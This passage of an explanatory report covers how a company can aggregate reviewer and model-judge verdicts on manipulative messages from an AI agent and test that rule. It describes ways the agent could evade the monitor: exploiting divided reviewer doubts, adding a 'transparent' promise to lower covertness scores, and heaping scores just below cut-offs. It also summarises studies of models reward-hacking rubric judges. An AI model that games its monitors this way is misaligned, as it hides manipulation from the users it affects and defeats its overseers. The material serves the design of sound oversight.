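Kornhauser and Sager expected that adding judges to a court would improve its performance, under reasonable assumptions about how well each judge performs. Here, a larger panel does better when reviewers vote on each condition, but it catches fewer manipulative messages when they vote on the verdict. Each reviewer recognises a manipulative message only 24% of the time, so adding reviewers makes a majority for the correct verdict less likely. For a larger panel to help with votes on the verdict, each reviewer would have to be right about each condition more than 84%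 of the time. Giving every reviewer a veto would do even worse, with a panel of five catching fewer than one manipulative message in a thousand.

Voting on the verdict causes fewer false alarms. Suppose the panel sees 100 messages that meet all four conditions and 900 that meet exactly three. A vote on the conditions catches 49 and wrongly flags 86, while a vote on the verdict catches 9 and wrongly flags 8. With the earlier costs of €100 for a false alarm and €900 for a miss, errors cost about €54,000 under the vote on the conditions and €82,000 under the vote on the verdict. If the two costs were swapped, as they might be for a regulator imposing fines, errors would cost about €83,000 under the vote on the conditions and €17,000 under the vote on the verdict.

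A panel can also reach the right verdict through mistaken findings. In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2006) find that voting on the conditions is always the more reliable way to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, voting on the conditions is usually, but not always, better.

Message A, the open threat, is not manipulative under the all-of rule because it lacks covertness. A vote on the conditions clears it 90% of the time, but the panel judges all four conditions correctly only 49% of the time. In the remaining 41%, it clears the message despite making at least one mistake, such as finding the threat harmless. A vote on the verdict clears the message 99% of the time, but a majority of the reviewers each judge all four conditions correctly only 9% of the time. These mistakes would matter if the company used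 the findings to decide how to retrain the agent.

### What an optimizer gains from divided reviewers

If the company trains the agent on the panel's decisions, the agent can learn which doubts get a message through. When the five reviewers vote on the verdict, a message passes if three of them each doubt at least one condition, even if they doubt different ones. The agent could therefore get a message through that looks accidental to one reviewer, open to another and harmless to a third. A vote on each condition would still flag that message, because three reviewers would have to doubt the same condition for it to pass.

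Suppose a message meets all four conditions, but the agent's wording gives each reviewer a 20% chance of doubting each condition, independently. A vote on each condition flags the message 79% of the time, while a vote on the verdict flags it 33% of the time. If the wording instead gives each reviewer an 80% chance of doubting covertness and no doubt about anything else, both methods flag the message 6% of the time. Voting on the conditions therefore protects the company when reviewers' doubts are spread across different conditions, but not when most reviewers doubt the same one.

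Under the all-of rule, a verdict of manipulation requires every condition to be met. If three reviewers doubt the same condition, which is enough to defeat a vote on the conditions, all three must also reject the verdict, so a vote on the verdict fails too. A finding of manipulation is therefore never harder to escape when reviewers vote on the verdict than when they vote on each condition.

The any-of rule reverses this. If four reviewers each find a different condition met and the fifth finds none, a vote on the verdict flags the message by four to one, but a vote on each condition clears it, because no more than one reviewer finds any given condition met. Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal follows this pattern, since either ground was enough to reverse the conviction. A company that uses the any-of rule and worries about missed manipulation should let its panel vote on the verdict.

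### Reviewers who vote strategically

Reviewers may also misreport their judgments to get the verdict they want. In a contract case that List and Pettit take from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. If the judges decide each issue by majority vote, the defendant is liable. The first judge can prevent this by also voting that there was no valid contract, since only the third judge would then vote that there was one.

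Two reviewers would have to misreport to change the verdict on message B. If reviewers 2 and 3 joined reviewer 4 in voting no on harm, that condition would fail by three votes to two and the panel would clear the message. Both believe the message meets the harm condition, but they would vote against it to get the verdict they think is right.

Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, find that a vote on the verdict gives reviewers no reason to misreport. The same is true of a vote on the conditions only if reviewers are "reason-oriented", meaning that they care about the panel's finding on each condition. If they are "outcome-oriented" and care only about the verdict, both methods lead to the same judgments in equilibrium, when no one can gain by voting differently. For message B, the four reviewers who want to clear it could reject every condition, and the panel would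 then clear it by four votes to one, as in a vote on the verdict.

The 49% detection rate therefore assumes honest votes on each condition. The company could encourage honest votes by checking a sample of each reviewer's findings on every condition, rather than only whether the overall verdict was right.

### Averages, medians and cut-offs

Reviewers who give scores instead of yes-or-no answers confront the company with another choice of order. Suppose they score every condition they accept at 0.6 and every condition they reject at 0.2. If the company first applies the cut-off of 0.5 to each reviewer's scores and then holds a vote on the verdict, the panel clears message B. If it averages the scores first, every axis gets

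(4 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.52,

and the all-of rule flags the message. If the reviewers had scored the conditions they reject at 0 instead, every average would be 0.48. Message B would then fail all four conditions, although 80% of the panel would still accept each one.

The order of pooling scores and applying the cut-off can matter even with a single axis. If five reviewers give harm scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the average of 0.64 meets the cut-off of 0.5, but three of the five scores are below it. The median, or middle score, avoids this conflict. It reaches 0.5 exactly when at least three reviewers give 0.5 or more, so applying the cut-off to the median always gives the same result as applying it to each score and then taking a majority vote.

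Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, find other advantages of the median. It requires only that the scores have an order, whereas an average also depends on the choice of scale. It is also harder to manipulate. A reviewer who thinks the average is too low can raise it by inflating their score, but inflating a score that is already above the median leaves the median unchanged.

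The best-known example of pooling judgments comes from the statistician Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 that about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of a million pounds would have pushed the average far above the true weight but left the median almost unchanged.

However, the discursive dilemma returns when several numerical quantities are connected. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. The averages also conflict, since they imply a total of €3,090 billion but the average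 estimate of the total is about €3,016 billion.

The same happens with message B if the company uses the mean rule with its cut-off of 0.55. The median score on every axis is 0.6, so the mean of the medians is 0.60 and the rule flags the message. But reviewer 1's mean is 0.60 and the other four reviewers' means are 0.50, so the median of the reviewers' means is 0.50 and the message passes. Averaging the reviewers instead of taking the median gives 0.52 in either order, because it involves only adding and dividing. With the geometric mean, the order matters even when averaging. Averaging each axis first gives 0.52, and averaging the reviewers' geometric means gives 0.48.

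Dietrich and List prove that no method can avoid all these problems when connections link three or more quantities. If a method accepts all consistent estimates, always gives a consistent result, treats reviewers equally and is neutral between rival sets of estimates, then someone can sometimes manipulate it. As a partial solution, they suggest taking the median of each basic quantity and calculating the others from those medians. This suits the company well because its rule already derives the verdict from the four axes. The company would take the median score for each axis and then apply the rule.

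The median also becomes more accurate as a panel grows if the reviewers' errors are independent and each reviewer has less than a 50% chance of scoring too high and less than a 50% chance of scoring too low. Dietrich and List consider these assumptions unrealistic. If all the reviewers have seen the same misleading evidence, adding more reviewers may not correct the error. Accuracy can still improve with panel size if misleading situations are less common than helpful ones, but it generally stays below 100% however large the panel.

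### Panels of model judges

Companies often use language models as reviewers because they are cheap enough to run on every message. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they make many of the same mistakes, so their opinions are not independent. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two answers.

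For the first three tests, Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that a simulation predicted for nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors:

| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
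| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best judge did at least about as well as the panel in every test, although a company could identify that judge only by checking the models against known answers. To estimate how much information the panel provides, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

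k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. In MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five judges would be worth almost as much, about 1.95. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Unanimity was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.391 to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy.

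Shared errors also change the comparison between the two voting methods. In the extreme case, where five model judges with 70% accuracy always give identical answers, a vote on the conditions and a vote on the verdict would both catch 24% of manipulative messages, the same as a single reviewer. With independent errors, the vote on the conditions catches 49% and the vote on the verdict catches 9%. The discursive dilemma would never occur, but only because the four extra judges would add no information. An optimizer would also need to find only one shared weakness to get past all five judges.

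Kohli's tests did not involve manipulation, and newer models may make different mistakes. But a newer panel of three models had trouble with another task that requires weighing several findings. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked models to check claims against evidence and let them answer that the evidence was conflicting. On 150 claims for which this was the correct answer, the panel declared the claim supported or refuted 18.7% of the time. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

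Xu then asked the judges separately whether the evidence conflicted. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had ignored it in their verdicts. A company might learn more by asking a model about each of the four conditions than by asking only whether a message is manipulative. But when Xu had judges break the task into parts, many of the errors remained, and the judges began to describe some one-sided evidence as conflicting.

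The company should also consider whether any of its judges comes from the same developer as the agent. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models advise legal clients, uses judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and excludes a judge when the model under test comes from the same developer. The final score is the median of the three judges' scores, or the average if only two judges remain.

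Excluding a judge in this way guards against favouritism but probably does little about shared errors. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Human annotators were more independent: ten of them were worth about 5.8 independent votes on the same questions. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models would do better than models alone.

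## Testing the rule before and after it is used

In Kohli's tests, people had fewer mistakes in common than models did, which is a good reason for a company to have people judge the cases it uses to test its rule. The company can run four checks before it relies on the rule, but a fifth requires data from the agent's daily work.

### Labelled cases and near misses

The company first collects messages, asks several people to label each one as manipulative or not, and compares the labels with the rule's verdicts. The labellers should see the message but not its profile, or they may apply the rule themselves. The company also has to tell them how to treat disputed matters such as open pressure, because otherwise the label on message A will depend on who reads it.

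Clear cases reveal little about where the rule's boundary lies, so the set needs near misses on every axis. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes how experts can make them by changing an example slightly so that its correct label changes. For message B, an expert could move the buried drawback to the first line and change nothing else. If the labellers judge only the original to be manipulative, the rule should flag only the original.

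Overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. Suppose the set has 40 clear cases and 20 pairs of near misses for each of the four axes, 200 messages in all. A rule that gives both messages in every covertness pair the same verdict, and makes no other errors, gets 20 messages wrong. It is 90% accurate even though the difference in covertness didn't affect its verdict in any of those pairs. The company should therefore report errors separately for each axis. Even a perfect result on 20 pairs is limited evidence, because a rule that fails on 14% of such pairs would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

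Using a language model to remove doubtful cases can make the test too easy. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect. It suggests that the validating model removes the pairs that the model under test would get wrong, because the two models were trained on similar text. The paper recommends sending those pairs to several human judges instead of deleting them. A panel of three people did better than every model validator on both of the paper's datasets.

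Akbulut and colleagues had two to five outside experts label each clear example of a manipulative cue. On their harder set, the judge's precision was 0.699, so about three in ten of the cues it reported were absent according to the human labels. That set contained no obvious negative examples, which is a reason to report results on clear and hard cases separately.

### Varying the weights and cut-offs

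The second check shows how much the verdicts depend on choices the company could reasonably have made differently. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed two steps for indexes that rank countries. Uncertainty analysis varies all the doubtful choices together and records how much the results change. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much of that change comes from each choice.

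The earlier calculation, based on how serious each kind of error is, gave cut-offs for the mean rule between 0.45 and 0.65, depending on how common manipulation is. Suppose the company tries 15 versions of the rule, combining cut-offs of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 with five sets of weights: one with equal weights, and four that each count a different axis double.

| Message | Lowest score | Highest score | Versions that flag it |
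|---|---|---|---|
| A, open pressure | 0.60 | 0.74 | 14 of 15 |
| B, middling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10 of 15 |
| C, hidden but harmless | 0.50 | 0.68 | 11 of 15 |
| D, honest | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0 of 15 |

The other 14 versions of the rule give a different verdict from the original (equal weights and a cut-off of 0.55) in 10 of 56 cases. Nine of those 10 cases involve messages B and C. The company can rely on the rule for D, and nearly always for A, but should send messages like B and C to a second reviewer.

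To find the source of the changes, the company can count the messages that each version flags. The share of the variation due to one choice is

variance of the average count at each setting of that choice / variance of all the counts.

The average count is 3.0 at a cut-off of 0.45, 2.8 at 0.55 and 1.2 at 0.65. The variance of these three averages is 0.65 and the variance of all 15 counts is 0.76, so the cut-off accounts for about 86% of the variation. The weights account for 6%, and the remaining 8% comes from combinations of cut-off and weights. Here a better estimate of how common manipulation is would help the company more than further debate about weights.

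The method of combining scores can matter more than the choice of indicators or their weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tests a technology index for 23 countries by randomly varying five choices. The method of combination alone explained about 25% of the variation in the average shift in rank, compared with 15% for leaving out an indicator and 4% for the weighting method. Interactions between choices accounted for half the variation. South Korea ranked 5th with an arithmetic mean and 16th with a geometric mean. Countries in the middle of the table moved most, much as B and C do here.

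A stable verdict can still be wrong. The all-of rule clears message A, a threat, at any covertness cut-off above 0.2, so varying the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't change the verdict. Only comparing the rule's verdicts with the labelled cases can reveal that it permits threats.

### Edits that should make no difference

For the third check, the company changes the wording or layout of a message without changing how it influences the reviewer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for model judges, includes paraphrases, format changes, and longer or shorter versions. The company could also add a sentence to message B in which the agent promises to be transparent, and leave the drawback where it was. It should show both versions to reviewers and confirm that equally few of them notice the drawback.

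If the promise lowers B's covertness score from 0.6 to 0.45, the all-of rule clears the message even though it is no more open than before. Optimizing against the rule would probably produce that sentence. ProRubric reports a similar weakness, found by editing medical answers before any training.

A judge that gives every message the same score would pass this check, so the company has to read the results alongside those for near misses. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested model judges on scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. The judges were much better at ignoring irrelevant edits than at noticing small edits that mattered. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the criterion fixed and reversed the response, which should have reversed every verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs, although some of the failures may reflect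 vague criteria or badly constructed responses.

### Training a test model against the rule

Manual edits test only the weaknesses that somebody thought of, so the fourth check uses an optimizer to search for others. The company trains a copy of the agent on the rule's verdicts in a closed environment, where no change reaches real payment software. People who never see the axis scores then judge the copy's messages as a whole.

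*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for this check, although it is about answer quality instead of manipulation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training, marked the answers afterwards.

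This design distinguishes errors by the training judge from flaws in the rubric. If the panel applies the same rubric and rejects an answer that the training judge accepted, the judge is at fault. If the panel agrees that an answer meets the rubric but finds it worse when judging without the rubric, the rubric is at fault.

To measure the first fault, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, every 25 training steps, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

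With the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, an external medical test, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The fall confirmed that the weak judge's scores had become misleading. With the strong judge, the model ended at 0.316 on HealthBench.

The strong judge did not remove the second fault. On 500 medical prompts, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

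| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain part of the decline in quality. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link as a correlation because they did not change the rubrics to see whether quality recovered.

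The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. They were also AI models, and each setup had only one training run. The size of the decline also varied, and on HealthBench questions the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. A company that uses human judges should ask a plainer question, such as which of two messages is more manipulative, and hide which one came from the trained agent.

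Suppose the rule flags 30 of 100 messages before training and 5 of 100 afterwards, while people find 30 manipulative before and 25 afterwards. At least 20 manipulative messages now pass. The company should have careful scorers score those messages again. If the rule would flag them with the new scores, the automatic scoring is at fault; otherwise, the rule is. Low covertness scores with harm still at 0.8 would show that the agent had avoided the all-of rule in the easiest way, by lowering just one score.

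The company should repeat the comparison during training, because a model can improve before it starts to exploit the rule. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. But the panel's scores came from the same rubric, so the signal cannot detect what the rubric leaves out.

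The company can also test whether its staff would notice exploitation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to identify when a model began to exploit them. The company could make its covertness judge favour the word "transparent" and see how soon staff notice the agent exploiting this bias. After repairing any faults in the rule, it should train a fresh copy of the agent. *RubricArmor* (2026) likewise repairs rubrics before training starts.

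### Scores heaped just below a cut-off

Once the agent is in use, its scores may show whether it has adapted to the rule. An agent that gives up only what the rule requires will send many messages that only just pass.

Economists look for the same pattern in people. US equal employment law covers firms with 15 or more employees, so an owner who wants to discriminate might stop at 14. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a test for such behaviour. It sorts scores into narrow bins, none of which crosses the cut-off, and fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side separately. It then compares the heights of the two curves at the cut-off:

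θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

θ is close to zero when there is no jump. McCrary found no significant jump at the winning line in popular elections to the US House of Representatives (θ = −0.06, with a standard error of 0.11), where voters can hardly coordinate. In votes within the House, where members can bargain, θ was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.08. Bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by the same margin.

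Suppose the company checks a month of covertness scores around the cut-off of 0.5:

| Covertness score | Messages |
|---|---|
| 0.47 to below 0.48 | 42 |
| 0.48 to below 0.49 | 41 |
| 0.49 to below 0.50 | 130 |
| 0.50 to below 0.51 | 39 |
| 0.51 to below 0.52 | 38 |

Based on the neighbouring bins, we would expect 40 messages just below the cut-off, but there are 130. Random variation would typically be about √40, or 6, so chance cannot plausibly explain 90 extra messages. The extra messages are all in one bin, so a curve fitted over many bins would partly smooth them away. McCrary recommends looking at the plain counts as well.

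The agent may still have done nothing wrong. Suppose the judge rates covertness from 1 to 100 and the company converts the rating x to (x − 1)/99. A judge that tends to give round numbers will often give 50, which becomes 0.495. If this is the cause, ratings of 40 and 60 should produce similar clusters of scores at about 0.39 and 0.60. A standard form for requests could also give many ordinary messages the same score. The agent may also really have become more open, but only as far as the rule required.

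The company can use the same judge to score messages written before training or by human colleagues. If the heap appears in those scores too, the agent's training did not cause it. The company can also train a test copy with a cut-off of 0.45. If the heap moves to just below 0.45, the agent is responding to the rule. People will then have to read a sample to find out whether the messages became more open or only scored better.

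The absence of a heap is weaker evidence. If one change of wording takes covertness from 0.8 straight to 0.1, the messages never gather near the cut-off. McCrary also notes that the test can miss movements in opposite directions, as when teachers raise some pupils' marks and lower as many others. With few messages, even a large heap may not stand out. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 publications whose methods rely on a cut-off, and over 44% of the tests could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. The company should therefore report how large a heap it could have missed. *Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD* (Crippa, 2024) extends this kind of test to rules that apply cut-offs to several scores at once.

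### What to record with each verdict

All these checks are easier to repeat if the company keeps the profile behind each verdict. It can then apply a new cut-off to last year's messages in minutes. It could not tell from the verdicts alone that B and C passed or failed for different reasons. The OECD handbook similarly advises breaking an index down into its parts to see what drives the result. The company should also keep the messages, because it will need to score them again if the scoring changes.

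The record needs to include the exact version of the rule: the weights, the cut-offs, any vetoes, the judge model and the full text of its instructions. Small differences in the instructions can change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving a policy's exceptions to another place in the text, without changing its meaning, accounted for changes in 6% to 9% of verdicts. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, which should alter verdicts, changed 32% to 71% of them.

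Finally, the company should record how each reviewer voted on each condition and on the verdict. If it recorded only "cleared, four votes to one" for message B, no one could tell that each condition separately had the support of four of the five reviewers. The individual votes would also show whether one reviewer regularly dissents on harm, or whether the whole panel splits on a certain kind of message. Messages of that kind are good candidates for the next set of labelled near misses.
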